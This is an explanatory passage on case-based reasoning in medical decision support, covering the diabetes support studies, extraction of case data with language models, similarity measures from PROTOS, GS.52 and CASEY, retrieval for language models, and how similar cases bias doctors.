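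Doctors still find such estimates hard. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024) asked 414 family physicians in Istanbul to estimate the probability of various diseases in described patients. Before any test result, their median estimate for breast cancer was 10 per cent, while the figure from published evidence was 0.2 per cent. For cervical cancer, their median estimate was 5 per cent, 500 times the published figure of 0.01 per cent.

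Both studies are about probabilities, so they do not show that doctors' other memories are unreliable. A specialist who cannot say what percentage of appendicitis patients have a fever may still describe a typical patient well. The builders of CARE-PARTNER relied on this ability when they wrote their prototypes by hand. But a collection of typical patients does not show how common each type is unless someone counts real patients.

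### Fifty cases from a small study

The 4 Diabetes Support System shows how much work it can take to collect real cases. When the project began, its builders had plenty of blood glucose readings but no usable cases, because clinics do not routinely record the meals, exercise, sleep and work that affect glucose. They therefore ran a study in 2006 and 2007 that enrolled 20 patients and produced 50 cases. The patients entered their glucose, insulin and daily activities on a website. For three periods of three days, they also wore a sensor that measured glucose every five minutes. Physicians reviewed the data each week, recommended changes and observed the results.

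Patients spent between 15 and 60 minutes a day entering the data. Only 12 of the 20 finished the six weeks, and some of the others blamed the typing. Those who finished presumably had more time or patience, so their problems may not be typical.

The program had 12 sets of rules for detecting problems. Marling, Vernier and colleagues describe its evaluation in *Towards Evaluation of a Medical Case-Based Decision Support System*. Three physicians and a specialist nurse reviewed a sample of the detected problems. They judged 77.5 per cent correct and thought 90 per cent would be useful to report to a physician. Three diabetes specialists also compared stored cases with their closest matches. They considered 80 per cent of the pairs similar and thought the matching case's solution would help in 70 per cent.

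For a second study, in 2008 and 2009, the builders removed the daily typing. The insulin pump's data went to the computer automatically, and patients described their usual routine once. The program assumed that they ate, slept, worked and exercised at those times every day. It counted food eaten within an hour of a usual mealtime as a meal, and any other food as a snack.

Patients found this much easier. Twenty-three of 26 completed the five weeks, and nobody left because of the time it took. But the program detected an average of 2.6 problems per patient per week, compared with 4.9 in the first study. The two groups were similar, and the builders saw no reason to think the second group really had fewer problems. More likely, the program missed them. When lunch was two hours late, for example, the program treated it as a snack and did not check for high glucose afterward. The second group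 also had less glucose sensor data, so the missing diary entries may not account for the whole drop.

The ratings went up all the same. In preliminary results from 18 patients, physicians judged 186 of 189 detected problems to be correct (98.4 per cent) and 181 to be useful (95.8 per cent). These figures need some caution:

- The program had detected 222 problems, and physicians did not rate 33 of them. If all 33 were wrong, the share of correct detections would fall to 84 per cent.
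- Each patient's own physician did the rating, whereas a panel had done it in the first study. The builders say that this change and some corrected software errors may explain part of the improvement.
- One patient accounted for 45 of the 222 problems.
- The ratings cover only the problems that the program found. Nobody had time to search the data by hand for the ones it missed.

A program can become more accurate in what it reports but less useful overall. A buyer who saw only the 98.4 per cent figure would not know that the program now detected half as many problems.

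The builders' first impression was that the missing diary entries made the program find good matches less often, because details of daily life had helped to tell one case from another. The 12 sets of rules also covered only the most common problems, so some of the 50 stored cases never matched anything.

One patient in the second study showed why the pump data was useful and why it needed to be collected sooner. His pump stopped delivering insulin without his knowledge. He developed diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and survived a heart attack. When the builders later ran the program on his data, it detected the pump problem at a point eight hours before he was admitted to hospital. But patients sent in their data only once a week, so the program could not have warned him in time.

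In the third study, from 2009 to 2011, patients uploaded data from their pumps and sensors every week and typed in only what the devices could not record. Twelve of the 17 patients completed three months. One participant typed with a single finger and found it so painful that his data contained gaps and mistakes, which led the builders to start designing a phone screen with buttons. This work did not establish whether patients got better. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2020 review, found no published results on the blood glucose of patients who used the system.

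### Hospital records and language models

A language model can do much of the manual work that once kept case bases small. For Auguste, the Alzheimer's program, someone had to search patient charts by hand. A current model can read the same kind of chart and fill in the fields in seconds, including onset times if the notes give them.

A model that extracts single findings with high accuracy can still leave errors in many cases. The Moscow poisoning system stored 86 attributes per case. If a model extracted each attribute correctly 99 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, only 42 per cent of cases would be free of errors. At 97 per cent accuracy, only 7 per cent would be. Most errors would do no harm, but a wrong entry for the swollen calf could change the diagnosis. A hospital should therefore ask for the accuracy of each important finding separately, measured against notes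 that its own clinicians have coded by hand.

Clinical notes are easy to misread. "No calf swelling" mentions swelling only to rule it out. "Mother had a pulmonary embolism" is about somebody else, and "?PE" means the doctor was considering an embolism. Doctors also copy text from earlier notes, so a symptom may appear in the record for days after it has gone. If the software stores the source sentence for each finding, a clinician can quickly check a doubtful entry.

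Even the best model cannot extract what nobody wrote down, such as the meals of the Ohio patients. It may also fill a gap with a plausible guess. Its instructions need to explicitly allow the answer "unknown", and the hospital needs to test whether the model gives that answer when information is missing.

Discharge summaries need particular care because the clinicians who write them already know the diagnosis and tend to mention the findings that support it. Cases taken from these summaries will look clearer than the patients did on arrival.

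### Who is missing from the collection

A collection of cases reflects how patients got into it. Hasman points out that the Leeds program's advice depended on local referral policy, which determines how common each disease is among the patients who arrive. In the earlier example, where 40 of 100 hospital patients had appendicitis, pain that had moved to the lower right side meant a 71 per cent probability of the disease. Suppose a family doctor sees 1,000 patients with abdominal pain, of whom 40 have appendicitis, and the finding is as common within each group as before. The finding will occur in 30 of the 40 and in 192 of the other 960, so the probability is 30/222, or about 14 per cent. A program that applied the hospital's probabilities in the family doctor's office would therefore overestimate the chance of appendicitis. A case-based program with the hospital's cases would make the same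 mistake, because most of the similar patients it retrieved would have had appendicitis.

Published case reports are more biased, because doctors write them about rare or instructive cases and journals rarely print an ordinary case of appendicitis. The reports are useful for finding a disease that a physician has never seen, but unsuitable for judging how likely it is. A system can use both kinds of source if it labels each case with its source and calculates frequencies only from records of consecutive patients.

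Privacy limits what a hospital can share. A program that displays individual cases reveals more about patients than one that only counts them, and an unusual combination of age, occupation and disease can identify someone without a name. In the United States, one of the two accepted ways to make health records anonymous is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including every date more exact than the year. Removing those dates would erase the difference between the two patients with abdominal pain. Shifting all of a patient's dates by the same random interval, or storing times relative to arrival, preserves the order of events. Under US rules, however, an expert may then have to assess the risk that someone could identify the patient.

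### Invented cases and Watson for Oncology

Invented cases avoid the privacy problem and can be as complete as their writers like. They can also follow this year's treatment guideline, while a ten-year-old record may describe a drug that doctors no longer use. The best-known example of their drawbacks is Watson for Oncology, a program for recommending cancer treatments that IBM developed with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. In July 2018, the health news outlet STAT reported that, according to internal IBM documents, the company had trained the program on a small number of "synthetic" cases, or hypothetical patients, instead of real patient data. According to the same documents, the program's recommendations reflected the views of a few specialists for each type of cancer.

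The documents also described unsafe advice. For a lung cancer patient who was already bleeding severely, the program suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said this was part of a test and did not involve a real patient. The reporting does not prove that the invented cases caused the error. But an invented patient has no outcome, so the "solution" in such a case is only what its author would have done, and nothing in the case can show whether the author was wrong.

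A language model can now write thousands of such patients in an afternoon. They are useful for testing whether software handles a blank field or a penicillin allergy, because the tester knows what should happen. As a case base, they have the same weakness as Watson's training cases, and their number can hide it, because a thousand generated cases of pulmonary embolism can be mistaken for a thousand observations of the disease. They also tend to resemble textbook descriptions, but physicians are most likely to need help with patients who don't. A system that stores them alongside real patients should mark them as invented and exclude them from any count of how often a disease occurs or a treatment works.

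## Finding similar cases

To use a hospital's recorded cases, a program must decide which of them resemble a new patient's. *Retrieval strategies for case-based reasoning* (Azuaje, Dubitzky and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes two kinds of program. Some compute a similarity score for the stored cases. Others organise the cases in advance, for example into a tree of questions, so that they need to search only part of the case base. A program can also do both, as PROTOS did.

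### A weighted score

The usual similarity measure, a weighted average, can also take partial matches into account. Each feature has a weight (w) and a match (m), which runs from 0 for completely different to 1 for the same:

similarity = (w₁ × m₁ + w₂ × m₂ + … + wₙ × mₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

In an invented example, a patient has had pain on the lower right side of the abdomen for ten hours, with fever and vomiting. The case base contains Case A, a patient with appendicitis, and Case B, a patient with Crohn's disease. The system's designer has to decide what counts as a partial match. Here, time since onset scores 1 if it is recorded in the same unit for both patients (hours, days, weeks or months), 0.5 if the units are next to each other in that list, and 0 otherwise.

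| Feature | New patient | Case A (appendicitis) | Match | Case B (Crohn's disease) | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain site | Lower right | Lower right | 1 | Lower right | 1 |
| Onset | 10 hours ago | 2 days ago | 0.5 | 5 months ago | 0 |
| Fever | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Vomiting | Yes | No | 0 | Yes | 1 |

The next table shows the scores for three sets of weights.

| Weights (site, onset, fever, vomiting) | Case A | Case B | Closest case |
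|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.5/4 = 0.63 | 3/4 = 0.75 | B |
| 3, 2, 1, 1 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 5/7 = 0.71 | Tie |
| 3, 4, 1, 1 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 5/9 = 0.56 | A |

The weights of pain site and fever don't affect which case ranks higher, because both cases match fully on them. Only the weights of onset and vomiting matter, and Case A ranks higher whenever onset has more than twice the weight of vomiting.

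The formula doesn't show which weights are right. Designers can set them in advance, ask experts for them, or have a program learn them from data. CASEY determined the importance of findings from its causal model of the heart. Anyone who already knows that the new patient has appendicitis can find weights that retrieve Case A, so the weights need testing on patients whose data were not used to choose them.

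Missing information can also change the result. Suppose nobody recorded whether the Crohn's patient vomited. With equal weights, a program that leaves vomiting out of Case B's score gives the case 2/3, or 0.67, and still retrieves it. A program that counts the missing value as a mismatch gives Case B 2/4, or 0.5, and retrieves Case A instead. A buyer should ask how a product handles missing values.

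### How PROTOS learned from an expert

PROTOS, the program for hearing disorders, did not start with a list of weights. A hearing specialist taught it case by case, and it used the specialist's explanations to organise its search. Bareiss, Porter and Murray (1989), in *Supporting Start-to-Finish Development of Knowledge Bases*, describe what it stored besides the cases:

- Links from findings to categories of hearing disorder. A history of noise exposure, for example, pointed strongly to noise damage.
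- A rating of how typical each case was of its category. The rating rose whenever the case correctly matched a new patient.
- Links between pairs of cases that were easy to confuse, with a note of the findings that distinguished them.

To diagnose a patient, PROTOS combined the links from all the findings into a ranked list of categories. It compared the patient with a typical case from the top category. If some findings did not fit, it followed the difference links to look for a closer case. It presented strong matches to the expert for approval. If a match was weak, it tried other cases and categories, and if none fitted, it reported that it could not classify the patient.

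One of the builders' examples is a patient with mild hearing loss, a dip in hearing at 4,000 hertz and a history of noise exposure. Early in training, PROTOS suggested that the ear was normal, because the patient had all eight findings of its most typical normal case. The expert rejected this, saying that the patient's three other findings were incompatible with a normal ear. PROTOS then tried age-related hearing loss but found no case close enough. The expert supplied the right diagnosis, noise damage to the inner ear, and explained how each finding related to it. PROTOS stored the patient as its first case of noise damage and added a difference link to the normal case, listing the three findings.

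After 175 training cases, the builders presented the same patient to a copy of the program that had no record of the first attempt. It found a good match in a case of noise damage with moderate hearing loss. It accepted "mild" and "moderate" as a match because the expert had once explained that they were sometimes interchangeable for this diagnosis. The expert now had to clear up only small points, such as that "notch at 4k" and "notch 4k" were the same finding. PROTOS did not store the patient as a new case, since the existing case would match any similar patient equally well.

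The builders trained PROTOS on 200 cases from a large clinic, roughly as many as an audiologist sees during graduate school. During training, PROTOS classified 82 per cent of the cases correctly, excluding the first case in each of the 24 categories. It stored 120 of the 200 cases. It then classified all 26 test cases correctly, comparing each with an average of about five stored cases.

A perfect score on 26 patients is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a program with a true error rate of 11 per cent would still achieve it about one time in 20. The test patients also came from only six of the 24 categories. In *Audiology Database*, the data file that the builders released, six categories had a single training case each, while the largest, inner-ear hearing loss of unknown cause, had 48.

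Reich (1991), in *Book Review*, asked why the test had no cases from the largest category. Bareiss (1991), in *A Reply to Reich's Book Review of Exemplar-Based Knowledge Acquisition*, replied that the expert had taken the cases in the order patients came to the clinic. This does not fully explain the absence, because if 24 per cent of the clinic's patients belonged to that category, as in the training set, the chance that none of the next 26 would is less than one in a thousand. The test patients therefore probably differed from the training patients.

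Reich also objected that PROTOS treated mild hearing loss above 2,000 hertz and mild hearing loss above 3,000 hertz as unrelated findings. A weighted score could give them a partial match automatically, but PROTOS needed the expert to explain the connection. Bareiss agreed that the tests left many questions open, and expected the program to do worse in fields less suited to it than audiology.

### Comparing a patient with a prototype

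GS.52, the program for malformation syndromes that a Munich children's hospital used routinely for many years, compared new patients only with prototypes. Schmidt and Gierl explain that each child had between 40 and 130 recorded features, so two children with the same syndrome could differ in dozens of ways. A physician selected typical cases of a syndrome, and the program built a prototype from their most frequent features, usually no more than 20, with the percentage of cases that had each one. One prototype included slow growth after birth (77 per cent), full cheeks (46 per cent), a high calcium level (30 per cent) and prominent lips (17 per cent). GS.52 had about 230 diagnoses and more than 800 symptoms.

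The weighted formula compares the same features in every case. In GS.52, the patient and the prototype have feature lists of different lengths, so the designer has to decide how to treat a feature that appears in only one of them. *Prototypes and Case-Based Reasoning for Medical Applications* (Schmidt, Waligora and Vorobieva, 2008) compares three measures. The simplest counts the shared features. A measure from the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis also subtracts the number of prototype features that the patient lacks. Another, from the psychologist Amos Tversky, subtracts both that number and the number of patient features that the prototype lacks. All three divide the result by the number of features in the prototype.

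The table below applies them to an invented child with 50 features and two possible syndromes.

| Measure | Syndrome P: 20 features, 14 shared | Syndrome Q: 10 features, 8 shared |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features only | 14/20 = 0.7 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| Rosch and Mervis | (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4 | (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6 |
| Tversky | (14 − 6 − 36)/20 = −1.4 | (8 − 2 − 42)/10 = −3.6 |

Tversky's measure ranks P higher because P accounts for more of the child's features, while the other two rank Q higher. PROTOS's early mistake shows why a patient's extra findings can matter. The patient with noise damage had every feature of the normal ear plus three more. The measures that ignore extra findings would give the normal ear a perfect score of 1, while Tversky's would give it 5/8, or 0.63.

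If a child has 130 recorded features, many will be irrelevant to any syndrome. Schmidt and Gierl found that the Rosch and Mervis measure worked better on children with Down syndrome (trisomy 21). With both measures, the correct diagnosis was always among the first ten.

Trisomy 21 is well known, however, and doctors mostly need help with syndromes they have rarely seen. Schmidt and colleagues tested a later program, which had nearly 2,000 cases and 229 prototypes, on 100 randomly chosen cases. They allowed each syndrome only once so that common ones could not dominate the test.

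| Position of the correct syndrome | Rosch and Mervis | Tversky |
|---|---|---|
| First | 29 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Among the first three | 57 | 57 |
| Among the first ten | 76 | 69 |

The results are much worse than for trisomy 21, and the best measure now depends on how far down the list a doctor reads. Schmidt and colleagues favour Tversky's measure because it put the right syndrome first more often. A geneticist who intends to check ten possibilities would do better with the other measure.

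Merging patients into a prototype also loses the connections between their features. The example above lists a high calcium level in 30 per cent of cases and prominent lips in 17 per cent, but it doesn't show whether the same children had both. A child with both would fit the syndrome well if the features had occurred together in earlier cases, but the combination should raise doubts if they never had, and the prototype would be the same either way.

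Prototypes also leave out the unusual patients whom a doctor may remember. Schmidt and colleagues remark that a paediatrician does not remember every child with measles, but may remember those who had serious complications or whose measles diagnosis turned out to be wrong. Schmidt and Gierl accept that the method suits only diagnostic tasks that can ignore the special features of single cases.

Porter, Bareiss and Holte go further in *Concept Learning and Heuristic Classification in Weak-Theory Domains*, saying that programs that use abstract generalisations are largely ineffective in fields without a strong theory. The routine use of GS.52 counts against this broad claim, since few fields have less theory than malformation syndromes. A system can also use prototypes to find the likely diagnoses and then show the individual cases behind them.

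A buyer also needs to know where the prototypes came from. In the later program, experts and software derived nearly a third of them from groups of real patients. Most of the others came from the medical literature, so they are effectively disease profiles.

### When similar cases give the wrong odds

Similar cases from a hospital give a family doctor the wrong odds, as in the appendicitis example, but a program can correct them if it has data on how common each disease is in the doctor's clinic. Suppose a rare disease makes up half of a case base from a specialist centre but affects only 5 per cent of patients in the clinic that uses the program. If six of the ten cases most similar to a new patient's have the disease, they suggest a 60 per cent chance that the patient has it, which is too high for this clinic.

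The program can weight each retrieved case by how common its diagnosis is in the clinic, divided by how common it is in the case base:

- Each case of the rare disease counts as 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, so the six together count as 0.6.
- Each of the other cases counts as 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, so the four together count as 7.6.
- The rare disease's share is 0.6/(0.6 + 7.6), or about 7 per cent.

The search raised the estimate only from 5 to 7 per cent, because ten cases picked at random from this case base would have included about five with the rare disease.

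The correction assumes that there are only two possible diagnoses, and that a patient's chance of entering the case base depended only on the diagnosis. A specialist centre may collect mostly severe or puzzling cases, which would violate the second assumption. Its patients with the rare disease will then look different from the clinic's, and reweighting cannot correct for that difference.

Ten cases are also very few for such a calculation. If eight of them had the rare disease, the corrected figure would be 17 per cent, and if all ten did, it would be 100 per cent whatever the weights. A clinic needs more retrieved cases to estimate a probability, but a doctor who wants a reminder of a disease to rule out may need only one.

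The same problem arises when a system gives the retrieved cases to a language model. If six of the ten cases are of a rare disease, they can bias the model towards that diagnosis unless the software also supplies data on how often each disease occurs at the clinic. Even then, the designer has to test whether the model uses the data.

### Searching by words and by meaning

Language-model systems usually search free text, so nobody has to code the findings first. The older method is keyword search. A widely used formula called BM25 scores a text higher the more of the query's words it contains, and gives rare words more weight. *MultiDx* (2026) uses BM25 to search a collection of cases that clinicians have annotated with a description, reasoning steps and a diagnosis. A language model then uses the closest cases to write a list of possible diseases. Another search looks for reasoning steps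 that involve the same medical terms as the new case.

Keyword search handles drug names and rare diseases well, but it can miss a case if one doctor wrote "breathless" and another "dyspnoea". Embedding search avoids this problem by comparing lists of numbers, called vectors, instead of words. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The software multiplies the vectors number by number, adds up the results and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. If a new patient's embedding were (3, 4) and a stored case's were (4, 3), the similarity would be (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. For a stored case with the embedding (5, 0), it would be 15/25 = 0.6. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

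The review *Large language models for disease diagnosis* found that most of the diagnostic systems that retrieve text used this basic method. Dr. CaBot, the program for diagnosing published conference cases, also uses it. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* reports that the program's builders embedded only the abstracts of journal articles, cutting them off after 8,000 characters. The search therefore cannot find articles without abstracts.

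A designer can triple the weight of calf swelling in a weighted score, but not in an embedding, where no single number represents it. "Calf swelling" and "no calf swelling" can have very similar embeddings because the text is nearly the same. Two notes may also match partly because doctors wrote them from the same template. A hospital can check for such errors by changing one decisive finding in a stored case and repeating the search. If the same cases come back in the same order, the search is not using that finding.

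Hybrid search combines the two kinds of score, for example like this:

hybrid score = λ × keyword score + (1 − λ) × embedding score

Suppose one case has a keyword score of 0.9 and an embedding score of 0.5, while another has 0.4 and 0.8. If λ, the weight on the keyword score, is 0.5, the first case ranks higher, with a combined score of 0.7 against 0.6. If λ is 0.2, the second ranks higher, with 0.72 against 0.58. The designer still has to choose a weight, but it now applies to a whole search method rather than to a medical finding.

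### Do similar patients help a language model?

In *MED-COPILOT*, Chen, Patil and colleagues (2026) built a hybrid search of this kind and tested what similar patients add. Their case base holds 36,000 cases. Half are intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised hospital records, and half are invented patients from the simulator Synthea. The team rewrote every case in the same four parts: what the patient reports, what the examination and tests show, the doctor's assessment and the plan. The keyword part of the search looks for specific items such as diagnoses, other illnesses and treatments, while the embedding part compares the course of the illness. The team used 100 cases to set the balance between the two, then kept it fixed.

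MED-COPILOT can also search 118 guidelines from the World Health Organization and 525 from NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England. It stores them as a network that links diseases, drugs and procedures by relations such as "contraindication". Users can switch the guidelines and the similar patients on or off separately.

In one test, the language model received the first three parts of 1,000 intensive care notes and had to write the plan. Chen and colleagues scored it with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original plan's wording appears in the new one in the same order. The other tests used multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams, and from the clinical part of a general knowledge test called MMLU. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025:

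| Information given to the model | Plan (ROUGE-L) | MedQA | MMLU, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.144 | 84.6% | 86.8% |
| Similar patients | 0.159 | 85.1% | 91.4% |
| Guidelines | 0.258 | 87.0% | 95.2% |
| Similar patients and guidelines | 0.291 | 91.2% | 97.1% |
| Ordinary document search | 0.221 | 88.5% | 88.7% |

Using similar patients alone helped less than using guidelines alone in every test, and on MedQA it raised the score by only half a percentage point. But adding similar patients to the guidelines raised the MedQA score by 4.2 points and the MMLU score by 1.9. On MedQA, an ordinary document search did better than either source alone.

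None of these tests measures the diagnosis of real patients. The plan test gave the model the doctor's assessment, which normally contains the diagnosis, and exam questions come with answers to choose from. ROUGE-L rewards similar wording, and the test notes came from the same database as half of the stored cases. Retrieved notes may have raised the score by showing the model how that hospital phrases its plans, even if the proposed treatment was no better.

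Chen and colleagues did not test the system with clinicians. They also did not measure separately how well the search worked on real and invented patients, so the benefit of the 18,000 invented cases is unknown. They note that there is no agreed standard for judging whether two patients are similar, which makes the search hard to test on its own.

*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) comes closer to testing diagnosis, although its system retrieves pages of medical knowledge rather than similar patients. A model diagnosed 200 cases in which evidence arrived over time. It was right in 63.0 per cent of cases without retrieval and in 64.0 per cent with random pages. Keyword search raised this to 67.0 per cent, another retrieval method to 72.0 per cent, and the full system, which followed links from page to page, to 75.5 per cent. The model gave a diagnosis too early in 47 per cent of cases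 without the knowledge pages and in 15 per cent with them.

The control with random pages showed that extra text alone did almost nothing. A test of retrieving similar patients needs the same kind of control. A hospital could use the same set of its past patients to test one model under four conditions: no retrieval, random cases, guidelines and similar cases. It would first have to remove each test patient's other visits from the case base.

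Relevant text can help doctors too. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* describes a radiologist with seven years' experience who answered 104 questions without help and got 51 per cent right. With reference text retrieved by a search program for each question, the same radiologist got 68 per cent right. The test involved only one radiologist, who answered the same questions both times, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The text again came from a reference work, not from similar patients.

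Similar cases should be most useful for questions that guidelines don't cover. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) is a retrieval benchmark made up of such questions, and would test case retrieval better than exam questions with textbook answers.

### How a similar case sways doctors

Doctors are also influenced by earlier patients who resemble the one in front of them. Lee Brooks, Geoffrey Norman and Scott Allen tested this with photographs of skin disorders in *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task* (1991). Doctors diagnosed a disorder more accurately if they had recently seen a similar-looking example of it than if they had seen one that looked different. A single well-chosen case improved the diagnosis, which supports the idea behind case-based reasoning.

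A misleading resemblance between patients can lead to a wrong diagnosis. In *Influence of a Single Example upon Subsequent Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, Hatala, Norman and Brooks (1999) showed people a heart tracing with a short description of the patient. When a later tracing with a different diagnosis came with a similar description, participants tended to repeat the earlier diagnosis. Details such as a patient's age and occupation are little help in reading a tracing, but they made the two patients seem alike. An embedding of the whole note can include the same details.

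In *Effect of Availability Bias and Reflective Reasoning on Diagnostic Accuracy Among Internal Medicine Residents* (2010), Sílvia Mamede and colleagues tested whether doctors misdiagnose cases that resemble ones they have just seen. In Rotterdam, 18 first-year and 18 second-year residents judged how likely a given diagnosis was in six written cases. They then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had different diagnoses. The second-year residents averaged 1.55 out of 4 on the similar cases and 2.19 on the others. The first-year residents did not do worse on the similar cases, perhaps because they were less experienced at recognising diseases by their overall pattern. With only 18 people in each group, the difference between the years could also be partly chance.

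Reading about a disease can have the same effect as seeing a patient. In a later Rotterdam experiment, Henk Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues (2014) had 38 residents read a Wikipedia article about one of two diseases. Six hours later, the residents diagnosed cases of other diseases that resembled one of the two. Their average score was 0.56 out of 1 when the case resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 when it resembled the other. A system that retrieves guidelines instead of patient cases may therefore also mislead doctors.

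In both Rotterdam experiments, the residents improved when they went back over the misleading cases and listed the findings that supported or contradicted their diagnosis. In the 2010 experiment, the second-year residents' score rose from 1.55 to 2.03. A program that retrieves a similar case can help with this step by listing the findings that do not match. PROTOS did this when it asked its expert about the three findings that did not fit a normal ear.

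## Adapting an earlier answer and checking it

A stored case can match a new patient on almost every finding and still supply the wrong diagnosis, as the pneumonia case did for the woman with the swollen calf. The swelling is one mismatch, so it lowers the similarity score only a little. The score doesn't reflect whether pneumonia could make a calf swell, and judging that takes knowledge of disease that the cases don't contain.

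Koton (1988), in *Integrating Case-Based and Causal Reasoning*, wrote that a program without such knowledge copies the solution of the best match and "hopes for the best". Her program, CASEY, took its knowledge from the Heart Failure Program, an expert system that William Long and colleagues were developing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). That system's causal model linked states of the heart and circulation, such as high pressure in the left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber), to the states they cause and to the findings a doctor can observe.

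### Mary and Oprah

Koton explains CASEY with two patients she calls Mary and Oprah. Oprah, the new patient, is 77 and has unstable angina (a type of chest pain that signals a poor blood supply to the heart), shortness of breath on exertion, and a heart murmur. CASEY retrieved the stored case of Mary, who is 67 and has the same three problems. Mary's case included a causal explanation of her illness, which connected her findings to states in the heart model.

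CASEY then listed the differences between the two women. The last column shows whether Mary's explanation had used her finding as evidence.

| Feature | Mary | Oprah | Used for Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 67 | 77 | No |
| Angina | Unstable, pain at the time | Unstable | Yes |
| Blood pressure | 148/90 | 147/89 | No |
| Heart rate | 99 | 84 | No |
| Temperature (°F) | 98.7 | 98.6 | No |
| Appearance | Sweating, anxious | No apparent distress | Yes |
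| Pulse | Normal | Slow to rise | No |
| Second heart sound | Single | Soft aortic part | Yes |
| Electrocardiogram (ECG) | Left ventricular strain | Left ventricular hypertrophy | Yes |
| Enlarged heart on X-ray | All of it | Left ventricle | Yes |

A part of the program called the justifier compared each difference with the causal model. There were three possible results:

- The difference is insignificant if it doesn't affect the explanation. Both temperatures are normal, so CASEY could ignore that difference.
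- The difference is repairable if the new patient's findings can fit the old explanation after some changes.
- The difference is fatal if the findings cannot fit. CASEY then rejects the match.

CASEY had to repair the part of Mary's explanation that relied on her ECG. According to that explanation, long-standing high pressure had thickened the muscle of her left ventricle, a condition called hypertrophy. The evidence was a "strain" pattern on her ECG, which Oprah did not have. CASEY searched the model for other findings that indicate hypertrophy and found that Oprah had two, a different ECG pattern and an enlarged left ventricle on her X-ray. It therefore kept hypertrophy in the explanation and replaced the strain pattern with Oprah's two findings.

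A simple similarity score would have counted the two ECG patterns as a mismatch. CASEY could match them because the causal model linked both to the same state. PROTOS, the program for hearing disorders, could learn such equivalences only from its expert.

After solving the case, CASEY stored Oprah's findings with her new explanation. It also gave the two findings that had supported hypertrophy extra weight in later searches, so that it would retrieve her case for future patients with evidence for the same states. CASEY also recorded patterns in features that the Heart Failure Program's model did not use. For example, the model did not treat a patient's sex as evidence for anything, although sex is related to heart disease. The cases could therefore supply associations that the model lacked.

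CASEY ran the full Heart Failure Program on a new patient if it found no similar case, if a fatal difference ruled out the match, or if the user rejected the adapted answer. It then stored the result, which it could adapt for the next similar patient instead of running the slower program again.

### A hundredth of the effort

In a second paper, *Reasoning About Evidence in Causal Explanations*, Koton (1988) reported that the technique produced the same solution as the causal model with, on average, about a hundredth of the effort. This mattered because Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) had written in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that programs that explored every case in full causal detail were too slow to be practical, even on the fast computers of the day.

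CASEY saves work only when the justifier accepts a match. Suppose the full model takes 100 units of work and CASEY's method takes 1. If 80 of 100 patients have a usable match, they take 80 units in total. The other 20 take 101 units each, because CASEY first tries to find a match and then runs the full model. The total is 2,100 units instead of 10,000, or about a fifth of the work rather than a hundredth. Early tests of CASEY used a case base of only 40 patients, which would have left many unusual patients without a match.

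Koton argues that converting the whole causal model into quick rules in advance would have taken an unmanageable amount of computing, because many heart patients have several diseases at once and the rules would have had to cover every combination. CASEY instead did the conversion gradually, and only for the combinations it encountered.

Computers are now far faster, so speed is a weaker reason to copy CASEY's design. The justifier is still worth copying because it checks a retrieved answer against knowledge from outside the retrieved case.

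### How good was the heart model?

Koton argued that CASEY's adapted answers needed no separate test because the justifier had already validated them with the causal model. That validation makes the answers consistent with the model, but any mistake in the model can pass into them. CASEY inherited one such weakness from the Heart Failure Program, which could not represent two states that jointly cause a third, and Koton called this CASEY's most serious limitation. For example, a moderately narrowed heart valve and moderately high blood pressure may together overload a heart that could cope with either one alone.

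Matching the Heart Failure Program's answer also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. In *Evaluation of a New Method for Cardiovascular Reasoning*, Long, Naimi and Criscitiello (1994) later asked five expert cardiologists to judge the Heart Failure Program itself on 26 cases, picked at random from a collection of varied and difficult past cases. For each case, two of them reviewed the program's reasoning.

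Both reviewers rated the program's first diagnosis correct in 25 per cent of cases, or about six or seven patients. At least one reviewer rated it wrong in 10 per cent. In the remaining cases, the ratings lay somewhere in between. The reviewers raised 137 issues about the detailed reasoning, an average of 5.3 per case, and 53 per cent of these were possible concerns that only one reviewer had. Long and colleagues sorted the issues by cause:

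| Cause | Issues per case |
|---|---|
| Controversies, misunderstandings or mistakes | 2.5 |
| Problems with the program | 1.8 |
| Summaries that were too simple | 1.0 |

The 25 per cent figure is not a simple accuracy rate, because it depended on two specialists agreeing fully on a hard case, and they often disagreed with each other. Long and colleagues concluded that the program could produce high-quality, detailed hypotheses but needed more refinement, and that the next step was to test its usefulness on new patients.

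The program had also gained a new mechanism for handling time and severity between 1988 and 1994, so the 1994 results don't measure the model that CASEY used. The older version may well have been worse, but this study can't confirm that. Even with the improved version, though, cardiologists had almost two program-related issues per case, so it is unsafe to assume that CASEY was right whenever it agreed with the older one.

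People who test language models can make the same mistake. A hospital that replaces a large, expensive model with a small one may check only whether the two give the same diagnoses. This measures how well the small model imitates the large one, but to find out how often either is right, the hospital has to compare both with confirmed diagnoses.

### Why most systems stopped at retrieval

CASEY needed a causal model that had taken years to develop, and few medical fields have anything like it. Teams that had a good model could already diagnose patients without any cases, though slowly, and other teams had no way to check an adapted diagnosis. Adaptation was hardest in fields with little theory, such as malformation syndromes, where case-based reasoning was most attractive.

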